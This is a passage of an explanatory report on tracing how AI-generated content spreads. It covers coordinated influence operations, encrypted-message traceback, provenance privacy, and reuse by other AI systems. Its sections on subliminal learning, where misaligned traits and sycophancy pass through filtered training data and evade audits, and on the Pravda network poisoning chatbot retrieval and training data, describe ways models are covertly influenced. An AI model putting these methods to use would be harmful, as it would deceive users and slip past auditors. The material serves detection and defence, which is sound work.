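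Their mathematics also shows why small groups are hard to find. They give each pair of accounts a score for how unlikely its timing is by chance, and the *signal* is how far the coordinated pairs' average score exceeds the chance level. For a group of *k* accounts among *n*, an exhaustive search can detect the group once the signal is above roughly

2√(ln(*n*/*k*) ÷ (*k* − 1))

To find a group of 200 among 100,000 accounts, investigators need a signal of about 0.35, but for a group of 20 they need 1.34, nearly four times as much. These figures are idealised, and no computer could search every possible group, so practical methods may need a stronger signal. Combining independent kinds of evidence lowers the signal required, and four kinds of equal strength, such as links, hashtags, replies and reposts, halve it.

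Two other studies from October 2026 also combine evidence. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (2026) shuffles the data to estimate how often each similarity would arise by chance, then merges the results for each pair of accounts. *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* (2026) found that detection improved significantly when it included the app each account used for posting. The app can help because an operator can easily vary the wording of 200 posts but may still send them all through one program.

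### How far an operation has travelled

Once investigators have found an operation, they need to judge how far it got. Cascade measures such as depth and structural virality describe one tree of reposts on one network, and an operation may use many networks. Ben Nimmo, in *The Breakout Scale*, offered a simpler measure, which the Brookings Institution published in 2020. Nimmo, who later joined OpenAI, sorted influence operations into six categories that investigators can assign from public evidence while the operation is still running:

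| Category | How far the operation has spread |
|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms |
| Four | Mainstream media amplify it |
| Five | Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it |
| Six | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence |

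Nimmo designed the scale for operations, but it fits the bank picture fairly well. The picture would have reached Category Four when the news site embedded it, and customers moving their money would arguably count as the concrete action in Category Six. The fake bridge picture that stopped British trains would also be in Category Six, no matter how few people had seen it.

The scale doesn't count viewers. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that it works for operations that need to go viral but not for others. It cites an operation that Anthropic reported in April 2025, in which a paid service used Claude to run fake personas that promoted clients' political views. Anthropic suggested adding measures for operations that depend on building relationships and joining communities. For example, a persona that spends a year befriending forty people in one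 online group could do real damage while remaining in Category One.

### A network that an origin check would have missed

In June 2026, OpenAI used the scale for a case that shows why following accounts is useful. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that OpenAI banned. Both probably originated in China and reached ChatGPT through VPNs, which hide a user's location.

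The first group, which OpenAI named "Data Center Bandwagon", asked ChatGPT for short comments and comic strips that blamed data centres for rising household electricity bills. X accounts that were probably fake posted them with links to genuine news stories. Fact-checking each post would have achieved little, because many Americans sincerely make the same argument and the deception was about who was posting. The operators also asked ChatGPT to polish their work reports, which discussed keeping backup accounts and separating their activity so that platforms wouldn't detect the coordination.

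The second group, "Tech and Tariffs", requested comments and cartoons attacking American trade and technology policy. It asked for the cartoons to show President Trump and leave out China's leader, Xi Jinping. One user called the social media accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform. OpenAI found X accounts posting the resulting text and images.

Those posts led to a third set of accounts. Since late 2025, a number of X accounts had been complaining that someone had stolen their ChatGPT data and that their lives had suffered as a result. OpenAI says the claims were entirely false. None of these accounts appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models, so a search of the company's logs would have found nothing, and neither would a watermark detector built for its output. OpenAI tied them to "Tech and Tariffs" through their behaviour:

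- Some of them reposted a message, which a "Tech and Tariffs" user had generated with ChatGPT, about American intelligence agencies hacking mobile networks.
- Accounts from both sets quoted the same post by an unrelated verified user within a few hours of each other.
- The accounts that quoted it had similar histories. All dated from late 2025, had few or no followers and had posted very little, and X appears to have suspended them all independently.

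Any one of these could be a coincidence. Strangers often quote the same post on the same afternoon, as Iannucci and colleagues' work on chance would predict. OpenAI partly addressed this by checking every account that had quoted the post, and all of them appeared fake. The company had a motive to find an operation because it was investigating claims about itself, but X's separate suspensions support its conclusion. OpenAI was more cautious about one "Tech and Tariffs" account that had posted images of the Philippine president also used by an earlier Chinese operation. It judged this insufficient to connect the two operations.

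OpenAI rated the "Tech and Tariffs" activity Category One. Most of the posts drew little or no engagement, and the company found no sign that real accounts with large audiences had repeated the data-theft claims or that the claims had spread beyond X. An investigator checking posts one by one for an AI origin could have found the cartoons but would have missed the related accounts that were posting lies about OpenAI.

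### Operators who switch models and platforms

An operator can also use several companies' models, so any one company sees only part of the operation. OpenAI's February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, describes a ChatGPT user, probably in Russia, who wrote articles and posts about African politics. The user asked ChatGPT to write image prompts for Google's Gemini and to alter a picture that Gemini appeared to have made. The altered picture became the banner of a Facebook page about Kenya. OpenAI began investigating after a lead from Meta.

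In another case, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who is now prime minister. The model refused. Some weeks later the user asked it to polish a report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without the model's help. The user's other reports mentioned experiments with the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek and Qwen. OpenAI followed a hashtag from the report to posts on X, the art site Pixiv and Blogspot, none of which appeared to contain output from its own models. The posts had almost no audience. The user reported that platforms had removed nearly 200 of the campaign's accounts within days, so OpenAI probably saw only part of the campaign.

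A third operation shows that a post's content may explain little about its reach. A user linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian network with a large following on Telegram, generated seven tweets from a single prompt. OpenAI found six of them, posted by six different X accounts. The most-viewed tweet had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least-viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers, so a harm score for the text could not have predicted the difference.

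An operation in a higher category doesn't necessarily have a larger audience. OpenAI placed the Rybar operation at the top of Category Three and the African one at the bottom of Category Four. Rybar's main Telegram channel had 1.4 million subscribers, while one of the African operation's Facebook pages had about 3,000 followers and three others had almost none. The African operation ranked higher because news websites had published its articles, many of them under the name of an academic who apparently doesn't exist.

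In all these cases, an AI company and a social network hold different parts of the evidence. The AI company has the prompts, which can reveal intentions that no post would show, such as the instruction to keep Xi out of the cartoons. The network has the reposts, view counts, sign-up dates and the accounts it has deleted. OpenAI could read some public posts and repost counts, but it acknowledges that only the platforms hold the evidence needed to check some of the Chinese user's claims. Meta could see suspicious Facebook pages but not the prompts behind their articles until OpenAI searched for them.

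The chatbot's maker could give the network a hash of the original bank picture and the time its model made it. The network could reply with the accounts that posted matching copies, which might show whether one person had panicked or 200 accounts had started posting together. Lantern doesn't cover financial rumours, so somebody at the bank would probably have to arrange the exchange by phone that morning.

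## Who can see the spread, and what does tracing cost in privacy?

The bank can phone the chatbot's maker and the social network, but even together they can't show it the picture's whole route. By noon there are copies in private chats and on websites that neither company runs. Messaging services, researchers and regulators have partial views of their own:

| Who | What they can usually see | What they can't see |
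|---|---|---|
| AI company | Prompts, outputs and accounts, if it keeps logs | Where a picture goes after the user saves it |
| Public social network | Posts, reposts, views, times and accounts | The prompt, and copies on other services |
| Encrypted messaging service | Who messaged whom, when, and how long the message was | What the message contains, and whether it is a forward |
| Outside researcher | Public posts, and whatever a network agrees to supply | Most viewing records and all private messages |
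| Regulator | What the law lets it demand from a company | Records that nobody kept, and services outside its law |

Regulators have a limited view of how AI outputs spread. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) puts its heaviest duties on platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU. When the EU opened an inquiry into sexual deepfakes made with Grok, it covered the chatbot inside X but not Grok's own website or app, according to PBS's *EU investigates Musk's AI chatbot Grok over sexual deepfakes*. The European Commission ordered X to retain data about Grok. AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed* argues that this data can help investigators judge X's safeguards.

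### What outsiders can get

Outsiders used to be able to watch some of the spread as it happened. Until August 2024, journalists and researchers could use CrowdTangle, a free tool from Meta, to see which public Facebook pages and groups were sharing a link and how fast its shares were growing. Meta then replaced it with the Content Library, which academic and non-profit researchers can apply to use but most newsrooms can't. CrowdTangle dated from before the DSA, when access to such data depended on the platforms' voluntary schemes, as the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, explains in *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025).

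X ended free access to its data feed in 2023. In July 2024 the Commission issued preliminary findings that X barred researchers from collecting public posts themselves, and that its process for granting access to the feed seemed either to discourage them or to leave them paying "disproportionally high fees". The programmer Simon Willison quotes these findings on a blog.

Article 40 of the DSA is meant to give researchers a legal right to platform data rather than leaving access to goodwill. The European Commission (2025) describes two routes. Under paragraph 12, researchers who meet certain conditions, including those at non-profit groups, can get public data from the largest platforms. Under paragraph 4, researchers who pass a stricter check can apply for non-public data through a national regulator.

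The second route opened on 28 October 2025 and has been slow. One team, including two people who had taken part in a pilot on how the procedure should work, applied for TikTok data that same day. About 80 working days later, the Irish regulator rejected the request on five of seven criteria, including proof that the team could keep the data secure, according to the team's account in DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026). Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). The next day, Brandstätter (2026) reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* that no researcher had yet obtained any data. Even if it worked perfectly, this process would be much better suited to studying past rumours than to responding to new ones.

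The first route should be quicker, but it depends on the platform's cooperation. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated systems, wanted data from several companies to detect "nudify" tools. Marsh, its head of tech research, describes these requests in *Sexualized images on X*. AlgorithmWatch applied to X in June 2025, and X refused, saying the application didn't show a link to the risks the DSA lists. Other researchers had received an identically worded refusal. AlgorithmWatch complained in July and later emailed X staff directly, but got no answer. Apple and Google made access to their app stores relatively easy, while Meta attached burdensome rules, some of which made it harder to report the harmful content researchers found.

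This is one side's account of a dispute, but the refusal is hard to defend. The risks covered by the DSA include gender-based violence, and tools that undress women without their consent plainly fall under that category. At the end of 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for offences that included failing to give researchers access to public data.

### Tracing a forward inside encrypted chat

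None of these rights would help with the family group chat. Apps such as WhatsApp and Signal use *end-to-end encryption*, so only the sender's and recipients' devices can read a message. The app's operator delivers the message but can't see that it contains the bank picture, or that the next message passes the picture on.

Tyagi, Miers and Ristenpart (2019), in *Traceback for End-to-End Encrypted Messaging*, worked out how a service could recover the route of a reported message and still be unable to read the others. Suppose Alice sends the bank picture to Bob, and Bob forwards it to Charlie:

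1. Alice's phone makes a random key, *k*₁, for this one message and sends it to Bob inside the encrypted chat.
2. Her phone also gives the service a row to store. The row has a tag, which is a code computed from *k*₁ and the picture, and a pointer, which is the previous key locked with *k*₁. Alice has no previous key because she is the first sender, so her phone locks up a random dummy key, *k*₀.
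3. When Bob forwards the picture, his phone makes a new key, *k*₂, and sends it to Charlie. It stores a second row, with a tag computed from *k*₂ and the picture, and a pointer containing *k*₁ locked with *k*₂.
4. Charlie reports the picture and hands over *k*₂. The service computes the tag, finds Bob's row and unlocks *k*₁. With *k*₁ it finds Alice's row and unlocks *k*₀. The tag computed from *k*₀ matches no row, so the service concludes that the chain began with Alice.

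Before the report, the service stores the locked pointers but the keys are on the phones, so nobody can follow the chain. Charlie can't learn that Alice was involved, even after receiving the picture. The service can still match names to the rows because it delivered the messages.

A phone does the calculations in less than 50 millionths of a second. Storage is more of a burden because the service has to keep a row for every message, which takes about 2 terabytes a month for each billion messages sent per day.

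This version, *path traceback*, reveals the chain from the first sender to the person who reported the message. Tyagi and colleagues also designed *tree traceback*, which adds forward pointers and reveals everyone the message reached from that first sender. They wanted a service to be able to warn people who had already received a false story, as the bank would want to do too.

### Who else a trace exposes

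Peale, Eskandarian and Boneh object in *Secure Complaint-Enabled Source-Tracking for Encrypted Messaging* that traceback reveals too much. If a journalist reports misinformation to the service, traceback also reveals who sent it to the journalist. Their scheme reveals only the first sender, while message franking, an older method, reveals only the person who sent the message to the user who reported it.

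The difference grows quickly. Suppose Alice sends the picture to three people, each of them sends it to three more, and so on for five steps. Someone at the fifth step reports it:

| Method | Accounts revealed, besides the reporter's |
|---|---|
| Message franking | 1 (the last sender) |
| Source tracking | 1 (Alice) |
| Path traceback | 5 (Alice and the four people who forwarded it) |
| Tree traceback | 363 (everyone else who sent or received it) |

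Source tracking protects people in the middle of the chain but not a whistleblower who is the first to send a document. It can also name the wrong person. Anyone who saves the bank picture from a news site and sends it to a sister counts as the source of that chain, although the real author may never have used the app. Retyping a message or uploading a saved file also starts a new chain, a weakness all such schemes share.

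India wrote a similar idea into law after false messages led to mob killings. Rule 4(2) of its 2021 information technology rules requires large messaging services to be able to identify the "first originator" of a message when a court or designated government authority orders it. If that person is abroad, the first person to share the message inside India counts as the originator, according to the Internet Society's *Rebuilding Trust* (2024). Someone in Delhi who forwarded a message from London could therefore be its legal originator.

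WhatsApp sued in May 2021, the day before the rules took effect. It argued that the rule amounts to keeping a fingerprint of every message on the service, according to *Government has no intention to violate right of privacy, says MeitY* (2021). The service can't know in advance which message a court will ask about, so it would have to keep records on all of them. Its lawyer told the Delhi High Court in April 2024 that "if we are told to break encryption, then WhatsApp goes", according to The Wire's *Disappearing Messages WhatsApp Says Will Leave India is Forced to Break Encryption*. The government replied that no right is absolute and called the rule a "reasonable restriction", in a statement reported in Madhyamam's *Govt respects right to privacy, India's IT minister counters WhatsApp*. The case was still pending in August 2026, according to Naregal's *Can India Force WhatsApp To Break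 End-To-End Encryption?* (2026).

The cryptographer Matthew Green made the strongest technical objection to tracing in *Thinking about traceability* (Cryptography Engineering, 2021). Green notes that police can already follow a message backward by asking each recipient who sent it, but this fails when people refuse or have deleted the message. A tracing system avoids that problem by making all users provide evidence about themselves and the people they write to in advance, whether or not they would ever agree to cooperate. Police then need only one account in the forwarding chain to trace it. Green calls revealing everyone who forwarded a message "a recipe for persecuting innocent people".

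Green also distinguishes what a message contains from who sent it, both of which encryption protects. Once a picture has gone viral, its content is no longer secret, but if it is a joke about a country's leader, a government that dislikes it would still want to know who passed it on.

The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi (2021), in *On the Feasibility of Secure Traceability in End-to-End Encrypted Messaging*, disputed WhatsApp's claim that experts agree tracing breaks encryption, and suggested building on message franking. The disagreement is partly about what counts as breaking encryption. Under traceback, encryption survives in the sense that the service still can't read unreported messages, but users lose the assurance that nobody can later prove what they forwarded.

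### Ways to reveal less

Requiring a report before a trace offers limited protection, because a single recipient can make the report. Tyagi and colleagues suggested requiring several reports, or allowing the trace only after moderators have judged the content, and left the details to future work. Green objects that preventing abuse is the hard part, and that researchers shouldn't design the surveillance first and leave the hard part for later. A government with enough accounts could also file the required number of reports itself.

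Another approach, proposed in *Impact Tracing* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025), adds uncertainty. A second organisation holds the tags, and the messaging service has to ask it whether the message passed between two accounts. The second organisation always says yes if the message did, but sometimes says yes when it didn't. Suppose the service asks about 1,000 links, of which 20 really carried the picture, and the false-yes rate is 5 per cent. It will get about 69 yeses, 49 of them false, so a single yes proves little about anyone. Heavy spreaders still stand out from the overall pattern. In simulations on real social networks, the scheme's list of main spreaders agreed with an exact trace 82 to 99 per cent of the time. The protection disappears if the two organisations pool their records, and one government might be able to order both to do so.

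*How to Trace Viral Content in End-to-End Encrypted Messaging* (Branco, Green and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to reveal a message's first sender only after it has travelled along a long chain, while everyone else stays anonymous. The paper proves that this can't be done compactly if anonymity ends exactly one step before tracing begins. There has to be a gap between the two, and if a message's chain falls inside it, the first sender is guaranteed neither to stay anonymous nor to be traceable. The design also relies on strong cryptographic assumptions, and long chains are uncommon in the public data, where most people share directly from the first poster.

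Keeping rows for only a short time limits what anyone can demand later. Tyagi and colleagues expect a service to keep only the most recent rows. But in their basic scheme a trace stops when it finds no earlier row, and a deleted row looks the same as one that never existed. If Alice sent the picture two months ago and Bob forwarded it yesterday, a trace on a service that keeps one month of rows would identify Bob as the source. This protects Alice, but Bob may be blamed unless investigators recognize that any apparent source may only be the earliest sender still on record.

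Responders often need only counts. The bank needs to know whether forty people or four million saw the picture, and in which towns, before deciding how many staff to put on the phones. The social network can give it those totals without names, and can send a correction to everyone who viewed the picture without telling the bank who they are. WhatsApp already labels messages that have passed through five or more chats, using a counter inside the encrypted message, so the recipient gets a hint about spread but WhatsApp can't read the count. Counts are little help in finding 200 coordinated accounts, though, and a very small count can identify someone by itself.

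### Provenance records and a journalist's source

Source tracing carries privacy risks even for people who never use AI. In July 2026 the human rights group WITNESS published *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, which contains seven fictional scenarios and was reviewed by about thirty experts. *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026) retells one about a documentary filmmaker. Her editing program asked for her name when she installed it and, by default, attaches that name to the signed record in every file she exports. She films managers confronting workers and anonymously sends the clip to a press freedom group, but the file still contains her name.

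Removing names may not be enough to hide who made a recording. In another scenario that Techdirt quotes, a human rights organisation leaves staff names out of its footage from a war zone, but the record still shows which tool signed it. The organisation has published other videos under its own name using the same tool, which few people in the region use. A hostile government can compare the footage with those videos to infer its source. It could also work out a photographer's movements from the times and places recorded in months of published pictures, even if no single picture is revealing.

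Checking a file can compromise the checker's privacy, because some software contacts an outside server to verify a record, and that server may log who looked at which picture and from where. Anthropic's file checker avoids this by running in the browser, but C2PA doesn't require other companies to do the same.

WITNESS supports provenance standards and wants them to include safeguards. C2PA's *Due Diligence Actions* replies that the standard permits anonymous signing and the removal of personal details, and requires no sensitive information. Paquin (2026), in *Privacy for C2PA signers*, goes further and considers how a news agency could vouch that a picture came from one of its photographers without being able to tell which one, so that no court could force it to name them. These measures protect the filmmaker only if they are the default, because she never opened the settings panel. They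 do less for the human rights organisation, because an anonymous signature from a group of twelve still narrows the signer to one of twelve people. They don't help at all if a government requires a named signature to publish.

### Reading content and linking people

Classifying outputs affects privacy differently from tracing their spread. An operator that screens 10 million chatbot outputs a day runs software over other people's writing and pictures, including medical questions and love letters. That is a large intrusion, though the operator already handles the text to answer users. The classifier needs no records of who knows whom, so it can discard each item after scoring it. A false alarm normally affects one user.

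A spread trace may read only the reported picture, but it produces a list of people and the connections between them. Most of them will have done nothing worse than believe the picture. Even contact records without messages can expose bystanders. When Delhi police sought WhatsApp data tied to the number of someone accused of fake bomb threats, a magistrate refused because it might violate other people's privacy. Bar and Bench reports that the police appealed to the High Court, where a judge asked whether the people whose numbers the suspect had saved even knew about it.

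The two privacy losses can add up. If an operator keeps a classifier's flags in a file on each account, it is building a history of a person as well as judging outputs. On an encrypted service, a classifier could run on the recipient's phone, warn that a picture looks AI-made, and report nothing to anyone. Users would lose very little privacy, and the warning might stop some of the bank's customers from forwarding the picture, but the bank would not know how many phones had shown the warning.

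## How can reuse by other AI systems be traced?

Some visitors to the news site's live page that morning are programs. A chatbot may retrieve the page when a customer asks whether the bank is safe. A web crawler may save it to an archive that companies later use to train models. An AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out multi-step tasks, may summarise it for another agent. Programmers similarly spread AI-written code by pasting functions from one project into another. None of these uses appears as a repost, and hash matching rarely finds them because models seldom keep the original pixels or wording.

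### Subliminal learning

The clearest known case in which checking items one at a time fails comes from training data. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can pass a trait to another model through data with no visible connection to the trait. They called this *subliminal learning*. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the standard experiment:

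1. Researchers give a model, the *teacher*, a standing instruction such as "You love owls."
2. They ask it to continue short lists of numbers. A typical answer begins "654, 823, 571".
3. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. They take a fresh copy of the same base model, the *student*, and train it further on the remaining answers. The student never sees the instruction about owls.
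5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal, or ask for something unrelated, such as a short story.

The student often names owls and puts them in its stories. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloud's team discarded 23 to 38 per cent of the number data at the third step and trained each student on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning instead of numbers, and the traits passed on included misaligned behaviour as well as a liking for animals. The effect was reliable in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but in the open model Qwen2.5-7B it appeared for only some of the animals.

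Training on any list of numbers might change which animal a model names, so researchers compare these students with controls trained on an ordinary model's numbers. When Cloud's team built the teacher and student on different base models, the trait mostly did not transfer. This suggests that the numbers did not hold a coded message about owls that any model could read.

Cloud's team had a mathematical explanation for a simplified case, which Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, develops further. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights (the numbers a model adjusts in training), and acquiring the trait shifts the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *J*Δ, where *J* records how much each output changes with each weight. A training step that brings the student's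 outputs closer to the teacher's moves the student's weights in the direction *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. To see whether this agrees with the teacher's own shift, multiply the two:

Δ · *J*ᵀ*J*Δ = |*J*Δ|²

A square is never negative, so the step moves the student partly in the teacher's direction or at right angles to it, but never backward. This holds whatever the teacher was writing about. In a small image model, a student trained only on the teacher's responses to random noise could recognise handwritten digits well above chance. The argument applies only if the student and teacher share a starting point, and it doesn't predict how strongly the trait will pass to the student.

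### What the follow-up work changed

In June 2026, Nief, Fu and colleagues argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect was a fragile by-product of one training method. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, takes less computation than full training because it adjusts a small add-on instead of all the model's weights. The trait passed best with a medium-sized add-on and not at all when they trained every weight. The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing text at the start of a conversation. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of answers with the system prompt used in training and in 12.9 per cent without it, compared with 8.9 per cent for the original model.

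Feng and colleagues disputed this in November. The best learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, depends on the size of the add-on. When they tuned the rate separately for each size, students with the smallest add-ons picked up the trait most strongly. After training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that favoured cats, the student with the smallest add-on named the cat as its favourite animal 87 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent with full training. More distinct examples strengthened the effect. So the same dataset could noticeably alter one company's model and barely change another's, and an investigator can't tell which from the dataset alone.

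The shared base model matters less absolutely than Cloud's results suggested. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained thousands of small students and counted those whose preference for the teacher's animal exceeded that of every control student:

| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among them, in percentage points |
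|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different model designs | 14% | 2.5 |

All these shares were well above chance, so traits can pass between unrelated models, but the gains are much smaller.

Tang and colleagues also looked for the signal in the data. They replaced the numbers in the lists with random ones, preserving only how often the teacher had used each number. This kept 40 to 92 per cent of the effect in one family of models and 5 to 36 per cent in another. Frequencies are a property of the whole collection, so a reviewer checking the lists one by one could correctly approve every list and still miss the pattern. Someone who compared the whole collection with the base model's ordinary output might notice the difference, but would first have to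 know which model wrote the lists.

A teacher model's preference may be easier to detect in ordinary prose than in numbers. In a variant called phantom transfer, which Feng and colleagues also studied, the teacher prefers something, such as the United Kingdom, and answers everyday questions. An AI judge that knows the preference then removes any answer that hints at it. The preference still passes to the student model, but later work found that people and AI judges can often identify it by reading the remaining data. Item-by-item inspection is therefore weakest for content such as numbers.

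Vo and colleagues tested whether a trait survives repeated copying. They trained a model to prefer owls, trained a fresh copy of the base model on numbers that model generated, and repeated the process with each new model for ten generations. The share of answers mentioning owls fell from 100 per cent in the original teacher to 55.6 per cent in the first student and 21.1 per cent in the tenth. The untrained base model mentioned them in none of 300 answers. These figures come from three chains, two of which the team chose because their teachers produced many usable lists. In another chain, the teacher answered mostly in words, so little of its data survived the filter and the trait died out.

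When the team removed the default system prompt, the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls, but their internal activity still shifted in the teachers' direction on every test question. A company that tested such a model only without the prompt would wrongly conclude that it lacked the trait.

Madl examined which checks could catch a hidden trait. In one test, the student's training excluded the name of a company that the teacher favoured, yet the student's probability of producing that name rose about 2,500-fold, to an average of 0.40. Scanning the finished model for unusually likely words can find this kind of change. Sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, was harder to catch. The student acquired it at 63 per cent of the teacher's strength, and it evaded all four audits Madl tried, in two families of models. For behaviour like this, Madl recommends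 controlling where the training data comes from.

### Records of data and code

A useful dataset record would include the model that generated the data, its version, base model and instructions, the filter used, and the date. It would also include a hash of the file and a list of the models later trained on it. Suppose a company discovers in June that a model it has used since January tends to approve insecure code. With these records, the company could find every dataset the model generated and every model trained on those datasets. It could then test these models for the same tendency.

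Software has an equivalent, the *software bill of materials*, which lists a program's components and their versions. When researchers disclosed a severe flaw in the logging library Log4j in December 2021, a company with such lists could search them instead of inspecting each program. These lists help when an AI coding tool adds a named library to a project, but they usually miss a function that a programmer pastes from a chatbot, because it has no component name or version. Finding those copies requires searching the code itself for similar passages, and a match may mean only that two people asked a chatbot for the same thing.

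Where no record exists, a watermark may leave evidence, because a model trained on watermarked text can pick up a faint version of the pattern. Tom Sander and colleagues showed this in 2024 with a watermark that, like the green list described earlier, makes some words more likely. According to Vo and colleagues, the trace was too weak for a standard detector, but a test designed for the purpose found it with provable confidence.

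The green-list formula suggests why such a test needs a lot of text. Suppose 51 per cent of the student's words are green, compared with about 50 per cent in unmarked text. The score is then *z* = 0.02√T, so reaching a *z* of 4 takes about 40,000 words, compared with 178 for the teacher's text at 65 per cent green. An investigator with access to the student could ask it for that much text.

A trace like this would show that the training data contained marked text but not how it got there. Because there is so much AI-generated text on the web, a company could collect watermarked text from a rival's model in an ordinary crawl without deliberately copying that model. Claude's watermark doesn't favour particular words as the green list does, so Sander's result doesn't establish that Claude's watermark leaves the same trace.

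### The Pravda network

Web pages reach chatbots through training, which can happen months before a model's release, and through *retrieval*, in which the chatbot searches the web while answering a question. Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a journalist who published an invented ranking of reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini were repeating it. Although Schneier's title refers to training data, the speed suggests retrieval. The route matters to a responder because a company can block a page from its search results the same day, but may have to retrain a model to remove what it has learned.

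The best-known attempt to influence chatbots through web pages is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin sites that published 3.6 million articles in 2024. One of its sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, according to The Decoder, so counting its human readers would make it look unimportant. Leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33 per cent of the time, according to *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025), a report for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites.

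NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims, each in three ways, which produced 450 responses. The percentages published by InfoRadar (2025), a Romanian defence ministry site, work out to about 151 responses that repeated the claim, 217 that debunked it and 82 that gave no answer. Seven of the ten chatbots linked directly to Pravda articles.

Later audits got very different results. They include *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, which tested chatbots in April 2025; NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026); and the Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026).

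| Audit | Chatbots or models | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | 10 | 15 claims from the Pravda network, each asked three ways | 33% repeated the claim |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?* | 4 | 13 questions on Kremlin-linked claims, giving 416 answers | 5% supported the claim |
| NPR | 6 | 15 Russian, Chinese and Iranian claims, each asked two ways | About 25% failed to debunk the claim clearly |
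| GDI | 2 | Topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media barely cover | About 70% repeated the claim, some with a warning |

The audits counted different things, so the table can't show whether chatbots improved. GDI's 70 per cent includes answers that went on to question the claim. Claude Sonnet 5 presented the claim as true in 28 per cent of the answers that repeated it (about 20 per cent of all its answers), and Mistral Large did so in 48 per cent (about 34 per cent of all its answers). The choice of questions also affects the comparison, because GDI deliberately picked subjects with little reliable coverage, such as a false claim that Russia had captured the village of Volnoye. When asked about it eight times, Mistral gave answers ranging from finding no evidence to stating the capture as fact.

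*LLMs grooming or data voids?* began the dispute over the cause. It criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions and for counting answers that flagged a claim as false among those that repeated it. The paper attributed most of the problem to *data voids*, subjects on which a search finds little reliable material. Of its 416 answers, 34 cited Pravda sites, all in response to narrow questions. None of the 34 answered questions about widely debunked claims, where one might expect such citations if the network had changed the models' general beliefs.

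This is good evidence against a broad effect on training, though it rests on only 13 questions. It is weaker evidence against deliberate manipulation, because a network can publish on subjects that nobody else covers and so supply the only pages a search will find. Lawfare argues that some false answers are unintended results of propaganda spreading online, while others come from direct attempts to corrupt AI systems.

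Training data could still become a problem. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), searched Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training. The archive held 37 English-language Pravda articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. That is tiny compared with the roughly 2 billion pages in each monthly release, but the articles might make up most of a model's training data on an obscure subject.

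Finding a page in the archive doesn't prove that a model learned it. DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, the opening of an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. The archive held at least 17 copies of the article, and the model continued it almost word for word. But the model couldn't reproduce articles from another Russian operation, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages. Most Pravda articles appeared after the model's training data ended, so DFRLab couldn't test them. Its claim that Russian propaganda has already compromised training data is therefore better supported for RT than for Pravda.

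Researchers can also trace reuse by following links. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) found pages on 919 outside sites that linked to Pravda articles in the year to July 2025, and DFRLab followed links into Wikipedia and chatbot answers in *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025). This method misses some reuse, because chatbots don't always cite what they use. GDI's researchers found that Claude sometimes searched the web without giving citations, so they had to read the answers to work out which sources it had used.

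Blocking the original sites may not be enough either. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude and compared 34 matched answers. The sites appeared in the search results for 30 answers without the list and for one with it. The number of answers agreeing with the false claim was similar, at 10 and 13, but these numbers are too small to show whether the list had an effect. One possible reason for the similar numbers is that other sites had already repeated the claims. For the bank, publishing a clear statement early may do more good than asking chatbot companies to block one news page, since searches could then find a reliable source.

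### Messages between agents

Agents can pass a false claim along without any person reading it. To trace its path, a log has to record which agent acted, when, what it had read beforehand, and what it wrote or did. Suppose a bank customer uses several agents to manage everyday tasks:

| Entry | Agent | Had read | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | News agent | The news site's live page | A summary saying the bank is short of cash |
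| 2 | Budget agent | Entry 1 and the customer's balance | Advice to move the savings |
| 3 | Payments agent | Entry 2 | A transfer of £8,000 |
| 4 | Travel agent | The customer's diary | A train booking |

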